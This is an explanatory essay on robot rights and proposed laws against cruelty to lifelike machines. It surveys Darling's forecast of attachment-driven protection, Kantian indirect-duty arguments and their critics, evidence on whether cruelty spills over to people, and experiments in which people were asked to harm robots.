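# Robot rights and laws against harming lifelike machines

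## What a law against harming machines would be, and why some expect one

Robot rights are legal or moral claims that a robot or other AI system might hold, or protections that people might give to one. They can be much weaker than human rights. One example is a law against cruelty to machines, which would forbid people to torment or smash certain robots, even ones they own. Kate Darling, who studies how people treat robots at the MIT Media Lab, expects such laws to follow people's reactions to how robots look and behave, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the machines. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, a 2021 interview for the online magazine OneZero, Evan Selinger asked her whether laws protecting robots would be based on arbitrary triggers, such as those that make one robot seem cute and another annoying. She replied, "Yes, exactly."

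The annoying robot in the question was Marty, which is six feet tall, has large googly eyes, and looks for spills at the American grocery chain Stop & Shop. Shoppers complain that it blocks their carts and that its eyes seem to watch everything. Darling's colleague Daniella DiPaola searched Twitter for posts about Marty and found that negative ones spiked when the shops celebrated its birthday with cake and balloons. So a face and a name don't guarantee a machine sympathy. Darling sees the same unevenness in the history of animal protection, where people rallied to whales because they can sing but kept eating chicken. She offers all this as a forecast. In the same answer, she told Selinger that she was not calling it the best path, and that she hoped talk about robots would push people to think harder about how they treat nonhumans in general.

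The idea goes back to *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a paper that Darling gave at the We Robot conference in Miami in 2012 and published in the collection *Robot Law* in 2016. A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through social cues such as gaze, voice or gesture. Darling considers whether the emotions that people project onto such robots could lead to limited legal protections, modelled on animal abuse laws. Her central argument is that if society wants to protect animals because of its attachment to them, whatever their capacities, it "may well also want to protect social robots regardless of their capacities" (quoted in Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling*, 2013).

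If people protect animals chiefly because animals suffer, the comparison with animals gives no reason to protect a machine that suffers nothing. In a magazine version of the paper under the same title, Darling (2012) grants that many will want to deny protection to things that do not actually suffer. She answers that laws on animals have followed popular affection more closely than any consistent biological criterion, a claim that depends on the historical evidence. She predicts attachment-driven protection, which is legal protection that a society adopts because people feel for machines, whether or not the machines feel anything. Her prediction does not depend on robots having moral status, that is, mattering morally for their own sake. It also does not depend on the indirect-duty argument, which her paper discusses too. That argument holds that cruelty to a thing without moral status is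 wrong because it makes people crueller to one another.

### Three different things called robot rights

Much of the disagreement over robot rights comes from the word "rights". In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, David Gunkel complains that people in the press, scholarship and policy debates assume any proposed right for a robot means human rights. As a counterexample, he cites a proposal by two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, to give social robots in the home a right to privacy in order to protect the family's personal data. Robots could have that right without also having the right to vote. A century ago, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, and a given right may consist of only one of these.

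A law about harming machines could protect them as an owner's property, prohibit cruelty to them or make them legal persons. These approaches would treat a robot dog, such as Sony's AIBO, very differently.

Suppose a woman buys a robot dog and her neighbour kicks it to pieces. He has damaged her property and owes her compensation, as he would for a toaster. The protection belongs to her, so if she smashes the dog herself, she infringes nobody's property right. If she throws it away and a stranger later sets fire to it, she has lost nothing she could sue for.

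A cruelty law for machines would forbid harming or abusing a machine, regardless of whether anyone's property rights were violated. It would therefore apply to the woman with the hammer, and it could apply to the stranger even though nobody owns the dog by then. Darling similarly points out that an owner can use property law to stop other people from hurting her horse, but only a wider law protects all horses, including from their owners. Such a law would not give the robot dog standing in court. Animals protected by cruelty laws generally lack standing too, and people still buy and sell them.

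Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, as humans and companies do. A legislature might give it to a robot dog so that a fund in the dog's own name can compensate anyone it trips. The dog could then hold money and be sued, but kicking it would not have to be a cruelty offence, just as there is no offence of cruelty to a company. If nobody owned the dog, there would be no owner's property right either. Legal personhood, a cruelty offence and an owner's property right can therefore each exist without the other two.

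Proposals to give robots citizenship or human rights get more attention than cruelty laws. When Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in October 2017, reporters called Darling to ask whether robots deserved human rights. In *The New Breed* (2021, paperback 2022), Darling recalls thinking that the citizenship was basically a publicity stunt. Her own forecast is about cruelty laws, which would not require robots to be citizens or persons.

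Whether a cruelty law would, strictly speaking, give the robot dog a *right* depends on the theory of rights, and Gunkel describes two. Will theory requires the holder of a right to be able to claim it on its own behalf, which a robot dog cannot do. Interest theory drops that requirement and so can include animals, but a machine that feels nothing has no obvious interest for a right to protect. Darling's paper uses the phrase "second-order rights" in a long passage that the legal blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012) reproduces. The label matters little to her forecast, because she is predicting a prohibition on people, which a legislature can enact without deciding whether the machine has any rights.

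It is harder to define which machines the law would cover. Darling suggests embodied objects that have some autonomous behaviour and are designed specifically to interact socially with humans. She acknowledges that this definition may be too broad, but that it leaves out robots that win affection by accident, such as military machines that soldiers grow attached to. It also leaves out companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, because they have no body. That omission is awkward if machines gain protection because people become attached to them.

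### Why machines attract sympathy

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human or animal traits, such as feelings and intentions, to things. Darling's interest in it began with a Pleo, a toy robot modelled on a baby dinosaur. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, she describes buying the toy and having a friend hold it up by the tail. A tilt sensor detected its position, and the toy squirmed and began to whimper. Darling knew that it was a machine, but she asked her friend to put it down and then petted it.

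Motion explains much of people's response in cases like this. Darling reports that people readily treat almost anything that seems to move by itself as alive, including simple shapes on a screen and a stick that an experimenter waves by remote control. Social robots add sounds, facial expressions and responses to touch. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whose research Darling draws on, thinks that this makes projecting life onto a robot different from projecting it onto a doll. A child who comforts a doll knows she is pretending and can stop when she likes, whereas a robot that demands attention may draw her in less voluntarily. Knowing how the robot works seems to offer only partial protection. Students at the Media Lab would put up a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot head with a moving face, because the face distracted them.

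Words can produce a similar effect without a body. The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Weizenbaum (1966) presented as an exercise in processing text. It scans a typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a pattern for that keyword, and puts some of the pieces into a stock frame. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" followed later by "me", keeps the word in between, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

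Weizenbaum had DOCTOR, his best-known set of rules, imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats; the patient assumes the request has some purpose. People typing to the program made the same assumption and credited it with knowledge and insight that were, as Weizenbaum put it, their own contribution to the conversation. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, quotes a later passage in which he says he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved. This tendency to read understanding or feeling into the output of a simple program is called the ELIZA effect, and it can occur in people who know how the program works.

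Reeves and Nass, two Stanford researchers, made a much more general claim in *The Media Equation* (1996). Drawing on many psychological experiments, they argued that people treat computers and other media as they treat real people and places. People are polite to computers, for instance, and respond differently to a machine with a female voice than to one with a male voice. Reeves and Nass proposed an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history only living creatures gave off rich social signals, so the brain responds to such signals automatically, whatever their source.

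A recent attempt to repeat the politeness finding failed. In the original experiment, which Nass and colleagues published in 1994, a desktop computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on that same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher, at 5.6 on average against 4.5, much as people tend to be kinder when an interviewer asks about himself. Each group had about ten people. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, and both groups gave an average of 5.7.

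Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them, which would explain why similar experiments have had mixed results. Participants today may also assume that all computers share data over a network, in which case those in the other room had as much reason to be polite as the rest. The experiment tested only one social habit, using a machine that the original researchers had deliberately given no face, voice or talk of feelings, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to a robot dinosaur that whimpers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* takes the replication into account but still expects people to respond socially to chatbots and large language models, because these are new and give richer cues. The replication did not test this. *One size fits all?* adapted for robots a task that measures small considerate choices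 between people, and found that participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans.

That last result is compatible with Darling's forecast, because people also treat dogs differently from humans, yet cruelty laws protect dogs. The suggestion about novelty would be a stronger objection if it held for social robots. Legislation is slow, so sympathy that fades once people are used to the machines might not last long enough to produce a law.

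### The four links of the prediction

Spelled out, the forecast is a chain:

1. Lifelike cues, such as a whimper or a face, make people see a mind in a machine.
2. Seeing a mind makes it uncomfortable to harm the machine or to watch others harm it.
3. The discomfort becomes a public demand for protection.
4. The demand becomes law.

The forecast depends on all four. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it (an illustrative figure), all four would hold about one time in four. They also require different kinds of evidence. A laboratory experiment can show whether a cue makes people hesitate before striking a robot, but not whether they would want to punish somebody else for striking one. Researchers can ask about that in surveys, although respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a proposal on a questionnaire. Evidence of how legislatures act on public feeling has to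 come from history and the legal record.

"Seeing a mind" in a machine can mean believing that it has feelings, or responding as though it did without believing so. Heyselaar recounts that Nass and his colleagues used "anthropomorphism" for the conscious belief and regarded the automatic social response as something else. Darling's case rests mostly on the response. DataEthics' *Robot Rights Might Come Whether We Like it or Not* makes a similar forecast but bases it on doubt. It argues that nobody can prove that a machine has no experiences, so people whose empathy leads them to believe otherwise will never be decisively refuted, and they will eventually demand rights for robots and perhaps get them. If science ever did show that a given machine feels nothing, the argument from doubt would lose its basis, but Darling's would hardly change, since she already assumes that today's robots feel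 nothing.

Someone upset by a video of a robot being mistreated can close it. To want a law, they have to think that other people should stop, including those who mistreat their own robots in private. Many kinds of discomfort never lead people to want a law.

The passage in *Silicon Rights* gives reasons for and against legislating in response to public feeling. If law is a social contract that should reflect what most people want, a widespread wish to protect robots is already a reason to legislate. Darling adds that people may act on strong feelings themselves if the law ignores them, so a small legal change may be worth making. But if law should serve the general good even against popular preference, public demand is not enough, and legislators must also weigh the drawbacks, including the burden of enforcement, interference with owners' property and the danger that companies will exploit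 emotional bonds with their products.

This prediction is about what would lead people to protect machines, and it could come true even if no human lost any rights as a result. The worry that robots and humans compete for rights is about the effects of that protection, and it assumes that whatever protection one group gains, another loses.

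## Arguments for protecting machines that feel nothing

A legislator can defend a law against cruelty to machines that feel nothing by arguing that it would protect people, because someone who gets used to tormenting a lifelike robot may go on to treat humans worse. Campaigners for animals used much the same argument, and its best-known statement comes from Immanuel Kant.

In his lectures on ethics, Kant considers a man who shoots his dog because it is no longer fit for work. Kant thought people owe duties only to beings that can govern themselves by reason. He accepted that dogs feel but did not think feeling was enough, so in his view the man violates no duty to the dog. Kant thought the man still does wrong, because he damages the humane feelings he ought to show to mankind, and "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men."

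The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the version for robots roughly as follows:

1. If people regularly mistreat robots that look and behave like sentient beings, they become more likely to treat humans badly. (Empirical)
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly. (Moral)
3. So people ought to avoid mistreating such robots. (Conclusion)

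In this argument, mistreating a robot means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral status. Flattery assumes the moral premise without defending it. Nearly all of the dispute is about the empirical premise, that mistreatment of machines spills over to people. To justify a cruelty law, a ban must also reduce the risk to humans, with acceptable drawbacks, and do so better than the alternatives. Whether it does is partly a question of fact and partly a question of values.

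In a passage that *Silicon Rights* reproduces from the paper behind her forecast, Darling writes that Kant's reasoning "logically extends" to robotic companions, and that protecting them may encourage adults and children to behave as people generally think they should. She also mentions a more modest benefit, that protection might make living together more agreeable or efficient.

David Levy made a similar case in 2009, but he worries about the effect on onlookers. He writes that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to accept such behaviour towards humans, even though the robot feels nothing. This gives a reason to stop people from abusing robots in front of children, but little reason to restrict what adults do in private. Kant's argument applies in private too, because the man in his example would harden himself just as much when alone.

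Flattery explains most fully how the hardening would work. A robot that whimpers or struggles sets off some of the moral reactions that a suffering animal would, whatever the person believes about it. Someone who keeps overriding those reactions weakens them. The same reactions restrain people from hurting one another, since nobody has time to deliberate about every encounter, so a person who has weakened them will behave worse towards humans. Each step is an empirical claim. Flattery cites several experiments, and also the anger on social media in 2015 over a video of a Boston Dynamics employee kicking the company's robot dog, Spot. This evidence supports the claim that robots set off moral reactions, but it doesn't show whether overriding a reaction to a robot weakens the reaction to a person.

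### Is a robot enough like a dog?

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio conclude that analogies with animals are misleading about robots' moral status and about how the treatment of robots affects the way humans treat one another. According to a summary by the University of Bergen, they accept that robots and animals are both "other" to humans, that people can train both and grow attached to both, and that both can help or harm. But they argue that robots, unlike animals, do not suffer.

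The fact that dogs suffer and robots do not is decisive for what people owe to the robot. It weakens the indirect-duty argument much less because, as Flattery points out, the dog's suffering was never Kant's reason for sparing it. The man hardens himself by ignoring what looks to him like pain, and he can ignore similar signs in a robot that staggers and whines.

Paula Sweeney gives a better version of the objection, based on what people believe, in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* (2022). Someone who kicks a robot dog believes that he isn't hurting it, unlike someone who kicks a real dog. He may therefore be forming a habit of kicking things he thinks are unfeeling, which gives him no practice in kicking people. Sweeney makes a similar point against Levy. Children who see a parent hit a laptop when it crashes need not conclude that hitting people is acceptable, and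 they would conclude this from seeing a robot hit only if they already classed robots with humans in some way.

Flattery replies that moral reactions are not very sensitive to beliefs of this kind. Nobody who protested about Spot thought that it could suffer. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that belief stops the reaction, but habits can depend on context even when reactions do not. A trainee surgeon learns to override her recoil from cutting into a body, and nobody expects this to make her more likely to stab people. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), John Danaher reports that Johnson and Verdicchio offer farmers and abattoir workers as real cases of people whose jobs involve a sort of violence towards animals but who do not transfer it to humans. These examples are imperfect, because a slaughterman who kills quickly is not being cruel, and somebody would have to measure whether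 anything carries over into the rest of his life.

Robert Sparrow suggests a narrower condition, that sexual violence against a humanoid robot can encourage real sexual violence only if it represents it. Flattery takes this representation to be something in the agent's mind. He argues that either people can react morally to a robot without representing a living being, in which case the condition looks false, or the robot's likeness makes them represent one automatically, in which case smashing a humanoid robot meets the condition. But even if people can react to a robot without representing a living being, it does not follow that their conduct towards living beings changes without that representation.

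Sweeney also has her own account of what people feel for robots, which she calls fictional dualism. It describes a social robot as a mechanical device with a fictional character laid over it. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, moves by itself, and its owner makes up a character to go with the movement. When the Roomba gets stuck under the sofa, the owner pities a character whose plans have gone wrong. Her pity may feel just like the pity she had for a gerbil stuck in its tube, but Sweeney thinks it has more in common with what people feel at the cinema. An audience can be in tears at the end of a film and laughing about it minutes later. Sweeney argues that nobody can harm the device, which has no agency, or the character, which is fictional. She adds that nobody would pass a law against cruel literature or decapitating teddy bears.

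If Sweeney is right, distress at the sight of a battered robot should fade about as fast as distress at a film. She believes that it does, and doubts that existing research shows any lasting effect. But this is a prediction about people, and Flattery remarks that the central claims of fictional dualism are empirical, which Sweeney does not discuss. The comparison with film also omits what worried Kant, since a person who takes a hammer to a robot is acting, perhaps repeatedly, and not just watching.

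In The Conversation's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* (2019), Simon Coghlan and colleagues imagine a robot that cannot speak and that struggles, tries to get away and turns to bystanders for help when someone attacks it. They suggest that such a robot might draw out pity or cruelty in a way that goes beyond responses to fiction, though they agree that people can pity a character in a book without believing that it feels anything.

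Coghlan and colleagues also consider kindness, which most of the debate leaves out. If cruelty to robots can make people crueller, kindness to robots might make them kinder in the same way. They think young children would be the most affected, because their characters are still forming, and that animals may be especially vulnerable to any increase in cruelty because the law protects them so little. They don't recommend legislation, and say that robot cruelty laws may be excessive in a liberal society. Their point about kindness suggests a reason for that restraint. A cruelty law can punish someone for beating a robot dog, but it can't make anyone look after one, so it would address the effects of cruelty without promoting those of kindness.

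### The evidence for spillover

Darling supports the link between different kinds of cruelty by citing abuse reporting laws in many American states, which recognise that people who abuse animals often abuse children too. Sweeney objects that this correlation does not show that one kind of abuse causes the other, since something else about these people may explain both.

A made-up town shows how strong such a correlation can be without causation. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 inhabitants are callous. Half of the callous ones hurt animals and half hurt people, but doing one doesn't make anyone in this group more likely to do the other. Among the other 900, 2% hurt animals and 2% hurt people, again independently. Then 68 people hurt animals, and about 37% of them also hurt people, compared with about 5% of everyone else. If the town kept all 68 away from animals, the number who hurt people would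 not change, so a ban meant to make people gentler would fail. Reporting laws would still make sense there, because animal abuse is a good clue to who may be dangerous to children.

Flattery accepts that research has neither established nor ruled out that hurting animals leads people to hurt humans, and that in some people a lack of empathy probably explains both. But he argues that continued abuse is likely to entrench the lack of empathy and make further harm to humans more likely, which would make abuse one of the causes. We can't determine whether this happens from the correlation between the two kinds of harm. Nor is it enough that his account is plausible, since Kant's argument was plausible to begin with.

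There is less evidence about machines. When he wrote, Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. Sweeney mentions a 2021 study by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues, which suggests that children do not carry the conversational techniques they learn and practise with artificial agents into their general conversations with people. Sweeney cautiously reads this as a sign that children may keep the two kinds of interaction separate. The finding counts against the idea that every habit formed with a machine spreads to how people treat each other. But Flattery attributes the harm to repeatedly suppressing sympathy, which a child using a conversational technique does not do.

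Research on violent video games is a closer comparison, because players attack characters that act out pain but feel none. Sweeney recounts that after several American school shootings at the end of the twentieth century, almost 200 articles claimed that shooting games make young people more prone to real gun violence. Many of the killers had also been isolated at school and diagnosed with depression, but the press treated these as minor factors. She considers the causal claim hopelessly weak.

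Flattery reads the research differently. He agrees that it has not established that games cause real-world violence, but he cites a 2020 resolution by the American Psychological Association. Drawing on many studies, the association reported that violent games are associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and with less empathy, moral engagement and helpful behaviour. Flattery also cites a 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson that found no link between violent games and aggression. Reduced empathy would matter almost as much as violence for the indirect-duty argument, since it is the change the argument predicts. But an association may have other causes, as Sweeney said about animals.

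Sweeney's own positive evidence has the same weakness. She cites a 2002 overview by Durkin and Barber, which reports that adolescents who play computer games, including the most violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, like school more, have better mental health and use drugs less. She takes this as support for the view that gaming helps adolescents develop. But it could equally be that adolescents whose lives are going well take up more hobbies, including games.

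It is also unclear how far results about games would apply to robots. Flattery expects a physical robot to seem more alive than a character on a screen, and therefore considers the animal research a better guide. Sweeney partly agrees, accepting that kicking a robot is much like kicking a person, whereas using a console controller is nothing like using a gun. But she argues that kicking a robot would feel different because it has no warm skin, sweat or blood, and she compares fighting one to grappling with a standard lamp. She thinks the emotional difference is greater still, because a person who smashes robots for fun has not overcome the reluctance to hurt something that can really be hurt. If robots are more lifelike than games, evidence that games are harmless would not show that abusing robots is harmless too. Evidence that games do harm would not settle the question either, if Sweeney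 is right that abusing robots leaves this reluctance intact.

Sweeney suggests that battering a robot might instead let people release aggression safely, or come to understand it, as she thinks some violent sports and games do. For robots, there is no more evidence for this than for the hardening effect. She also notes that large audiences, including children, watch boxers beat each other severely. If spectators' distress were enough to justify banning harm to robots, it would be hard to see why boxing should remain legal.

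Danaher doubts that good evidence will arrive soon. Research on violent media is contentious, the effects it finds are often weak, and researchers and funders have conclusions they want to reach. Violence also has many causes, and he thinks it naive to expect any single one, such as violence to robots, to have an outsized influence. Flattery adds that ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers test whether participants go on to assault people, which is one reason the lack of evidence for real violence is unsurprising. This is a good reason not to treat the premise as refuted, but it does not confirm it.

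An experiment that measured a milder outcome could still give better evidence than anything above. Researchers would randomly assign adults to one of three tasks, which they would repeat over several months. One group would hit a robot that cries out and struggles, another would hit an equally solid machine that does not react, and a third would look after the robot that reacts. Some weeks later, observers who did not know which task each person had done would record how that person treated a stranger, for example whether they gave something up to help the stranger or took the stranger's money when they could. The researchers would publish their predictions and method of analysis beforehand.

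The most important comparison is between the two groups that hit something, because it separates the effect of ignoring apparent pain from the effect of hitting. If people who had hit the crying robot treated strangers worse, the spillover premise would have its first solid support. If a study large enough to detect a small effect found no difference, that would be strong evidence against the premise, at least for adults. The third group would test the suggestion about kindness. Testing Levy's worry would require a separate study of children who only watch. Showing them months of abuse would be hard to justify, so researchers might have to follow families that already own such robots.

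### From a moral reason to a law

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson would not wait for such results. Flattery quotes her as requiring respectful treatment of things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards humans. That standard covers much more than robots. Flattery acknowledges that a state that banned everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly would have to ban a third drink, and perhaps stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that only very lifelike robots would need protection, and that any attempt to legislate morality faces the same problem of where to stop. But supporters of a narrow ban must still explain why the law should forbid smashing robots, when the harm to others is conjecture, while permitting heavy drinking, when the harm is well known.

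Disapproval can also discourage some of the behavior that a cruelty law would forbid, without police or courts. Sweeney observes that a parent who taught a child to destroy all its teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies would break no law, although nobody would call it good parenting. Kamil Mamak, whom Flattery cites, objects to violence against robots in public, where it distresses other people, but thinks the state should not ban it in private. A law against only public violence would resemble a rule against public indecency.

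Flattery finds that his own argument supports building fewer lifelike robots rather than giving them rights. The argument is meant to protect humans from a risk that lifelike robots create, and building fewer of them is the surer way to reduce it. He therefore proposes that, other things being equal, designers should minimize the appearance of sentience in robots that people will interact with. Johnson and Verdicchio had already argued along these lines, in a passage that Danaher quotes. They wrote that if cruelty to humanoid robots proved to make people cruel to each other, society could restrict either what people do to the robots or how the robots are designed. Engineers can leave out a robot's whimper, but this approach has no equivalent for dogs because breeders cannot remove their capacity to suffer.

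Flattery distinguishes his principle from an earlier one by Margaret Boden and colleagues, who wanted it to be clear that robots are machines so that nobody could use an illusion of feeling to exploit vulnerable users. A see-through panel exposing the circuits would satisfy their principle but not Flattery's, because people watching would still react to the robot's whimper.

Danaher thinks the design solution would be hard to carry out. People seem to see a mind in anything that displays agency, and agency is close to essential to being a robot, so the advice nearly amounts to saying that nobody should build robots. He also expects many engineers to keep wanting to build humanlike robots, whatever ethicists tell them. Flattery replies to the first point that his principle concerns reactions people cannot help. In the 1970s many people kept ordinary rocks as pets, and no design principle could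 stop someone from being fond of a rock. He also allows exceptions where a lifelike robot does enough good, for instance in health care, or perhaps by helping some people improve their character, which is the benefit Coghlan and colleagues hope for.

A cruelty law might even work against the design solution. Darling concedes in *Silicon Rights* that legal protection could raise the market value of social robots and so speed up their spread. More people would then have lifelike robots at home, and on the indirect-duty argument each robot is an opportunity for someone to become crueller. Darling says protection could instead discourage production, as well as research that society might want. Sweeney fears this outcome. Hospitals and care homes use robots such as PARO, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, partly because a live animal would raise its own ethical problems, and she thinks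 rights for the seal would be an unwelcome obstacle to using it. Darling also reports that some people think social robots encourage a society that no longer distinguishes the real from the fake, and they could see legal protection as a further step in that direction.

### Arguments that do not need spillover

Everyone in the dispute over spillover can agree that nobody owes the robot anything, and some philosophers fault the indirect-duty argument for this. Gunkel complains that Darling's proposal "remains thoroughly anthropocentric" because it would protect robots for the sake of humans. Mark Coeckelbergh suspects that it conflicts with a common intuition that a reason for moral concern should come at least partly from the well-being or status of the one who receives it. (Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object from the opposite side, that concern for robots distracts from the humans whom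 technology harms.) Flattery replies that the argument starts from the assumption that robots have no moral status. On that assumption, a robot is not someone humans can exploit, and anyone who finds the result unsatisfying should dispute the assumption.

Most philosophers hold that a being has moral status because of what it is in itself, usually because it is conscious or can feel pleasure and pain. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel dispute this view. They point out that philosophers disagree about which property matters and what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can look inside another being to check. They favour a relational view, on which moral standing comes from how beings relate and respond to one another, including how people speak. On Coeckelbergh's account, an owner who names her robot dog and says "he" instead of "it" is helping to shape the standing that the dog has for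 her.

Coeckelbergh has also drawn practical conclusions from the relational view without taking a position on what the robot feels. If a patient takes comfort from a care robot, other people have a reason not to hit it, because they ought to respect the patient's feelings. This holds even if hitting robots never makes anyone more violent, and even if the patient knows that the robot is a machine. The argument comes close to a moral defence of protecting robots because people are attached to them, whereas Darling only predicts that such protection will arise.

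The most serious difficulty for the relational view, which bases moral standing on how people relate to something, is that people may relate to others badly. If a family loves one of two identical robot dogs and the other has never left its box, the first has a standing that the second lacks, although neither dog can notice any difference. That may be tolerable for robots, but it is much harder to accept for a stray that nobody wants, or for people whom a slave-owning society treated as tools. If their standing depended on how that society related to them, it is not obvious what the slave-owners got wrong.

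Coeckelbergh responds that societies learn from moral experience, so not every way of relating to others is acceptable, and that appeals to inner properties also have a poor record. Kant was confident that dogs have no moral standing of their own, and few people would now agree. But much of what people have learned since Kant is about the dogs themselves and how much their suffering matters. This change is easier to describe as the discovery of a mistake if the dogs had a claim all along. Coeckelbergh does allow direct claims to count alongside indirect ones. The case of the stray is then a much weaker objection, because a relation can add protection without its absence taking any away. This makes his position a sensible supplement to the usual view, but it offers no protection to a robot dog that nobody loves.

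In his defence of ethical behaviourism, Danaher is willing to accept the usual view that moral status depends on sentience, and asks what could justify believing that another being is sentient. Feelings are private, so the evidence must be something other people can observe. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence and overrides every other kind. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that everyone agrees has moral status, and nothing else in its behaviour points the other way, people should treat it as having that status too. Danaher does not claim that present robots match animals in this respect, but he objects to Johnson and Verdicchio's confidence that even future robots could suffer only metaphorically. Nobody has direct access to a dog's feelings either, so he sees no way to distinguish metaphorical suffering from actual suffering except by behaviour.

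Danaher argues that once a machine acts in every respect like a creature that feels, nobody is in a position to say that it feels nothing. Strictly speaking, then, he is not arguing for protecting machines that feel nothing. His argument does not depend on evidence of spillover or on anyone being fond of the machine.

An obvious objection to Danaher's rule is that a manufacturer can produce the behaviour on purpose. A dog's yelp is good evidence of pain partly because nobody designed it to move us. Darling's toy dinosaur whimpered because it had a tilt sensor and somebody had decided that a baby dinosaur held by the tail should whimper. This explains the whimper completely without mentioning pain, but Danaher's rule gives the explanation no weight because it isn't a fact about the toy's behaviour.

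He could answer that the dinosaur fails his test anyway, because it does little else that a real animal does. He also denies that people understand their machines as well as Johnson and Verdicchio suppose, because teams assemble robots from parts and programs that others have made, and some of the software is opaque even to experts. The reply from the tilt sensor is certainly weaker for a machine whose workings nobody can trace. But behaviour supports the belief that a machine feels only to the extent that the behaviour is more likely if the machine feels than if it does not. If a competent company sets out to build a robot that acts as though it were in pain, the robot will act that way whether or not it feels pain, so its behaviour should hardly change anyone's mind.

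## Experiments on whether people will harm a machine

Darling first tested whether people would harm a lifelike machine in a workshop at the 2013 Lift conference in Geneva, which she describes in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021). She and Hannes Gassert, one of the conference's organisers, bought five Pleos, which are robotic toy dinosaurs. About 30 people, aged roughly 25 to 40, split into five groups and spent some 45 minutes playing with the dinosaurs, naming them and dressing them up for a fashion show. Darling and Gassert then had each group leash its Pleo to a table leg and go for coffee. When the groups came back, the two announced that the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment.

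A few people tapped their dinosaur on the back. One took out the batteries and explained, a little sheepishly, that she wanted to save it from pain. The hosts uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, but nobody would use them. They offered to spare a group's Pleo if one of its members hit another group's with the hammer. A woman agreed to try, but stopped in mid-swing and petted the dinosaur. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo only when the hosts threatened to destroy all five unless somebody struck one with the hatchet.

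The workshop showed what people did as well as what they felt, but it was a demonstration without controls. All the participants had played with a toy dinosaur before being asked to destroy one with a hatchet, and the hosts did not ask anyone to smash an ordinary object, such as a toaster, for comparison. People giggled at their own reactions and could all see one another refusing, so some of the protest may have been play-acting. Darling herself says that it wasn't science. Participants are unlikely to have refused out of concern for somebody's property, though, because the hosts had assured them that damage to the toys was fine.

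Darling also describes a small test that did include comparisons, which the hosts of the podcast Radiolab ran in 2011. Six children of about seven or eight held three things upside down: a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a furry talking toy that says "Me scared!" when somebody turns it over. On average, they put the hamster back after eight seconds and the Furby after about a minute. They held the doll for about five minutes and stopped only because their arms got tired. Six children are too few to establish much, but the order is what one would expect if the toy's complaint affected them in the same way as the hamster's squirming, though less strongly.

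### Harming a robot under orders

An experiment at the Technical University of Eindhoven had come out very differently eight years before the workshop. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005) repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told his participants to teach words to a learner and to give him a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain. In Eindhoven the learner was a robot with a mobile face and arms. As the voltage rose in 15-volt steps, the robot shook harder and a synthesized voice produced lines such as "Please, please stop." The experimenter stayed in the room and urged anyone who wanted to stop to carry on, giving up only after three attempts.

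All 20 participants, who were students or employees of the university, gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In Milgram's version, 40% of people had gone that far, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. From this behaviour, Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans.

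The comparison is rough because the human figures came from Milgram's participants, decades earlier, and not from a second group in Eindhoven. The sample is also small. Even if one person in seven would refuse, a group of 20 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time. Bartneck and Hu (2008) acknowledge in *Exploring the abuse of robots* that, because everybody reached the top of the scale, the experiment could not show how much further they might have gone. They also report that in a version by Mel Slater and colleagues, 17 of 20 people gave the highest shock to a character in virtual reality.

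For predicting laws, the participants' obedience is a more important limitation of the Eindhoven experiment than its sample size. Many of Milgram's participants gave what they believed were dangerous shocks to a man, but nobody concludes from this that the public is indifferent to assault. People who do something at a scientist's insistence may still want the law to forbid it. The Eindhoven result is therefore good evidence that people easily set aside their sympathy for a robot under pressure, but weak evidence of what they would want others to do.

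Bartneck and Hu then asked 25 design students to kill a robot with a hammer. The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a small kit that moves towards light. The researchers adjusted its sensors so that a "smart" version could follow a flashlight easily and a "stupid" one kept veering to one side. Each student played with the robot for three minutes, after which a computer always announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and explained that the robot had to die before it could pass on its genes.

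The students destroyed every robot the researchers had bought. The robot's intelligence significantly affected how many times they hit it, but not how badly they damaged it. Some groups in this comparison had only five people. A camera fault left two thirds of the recordings without sound, so the researchers could not measure how long students hesitated or how often the experimenter had to repeat the order.

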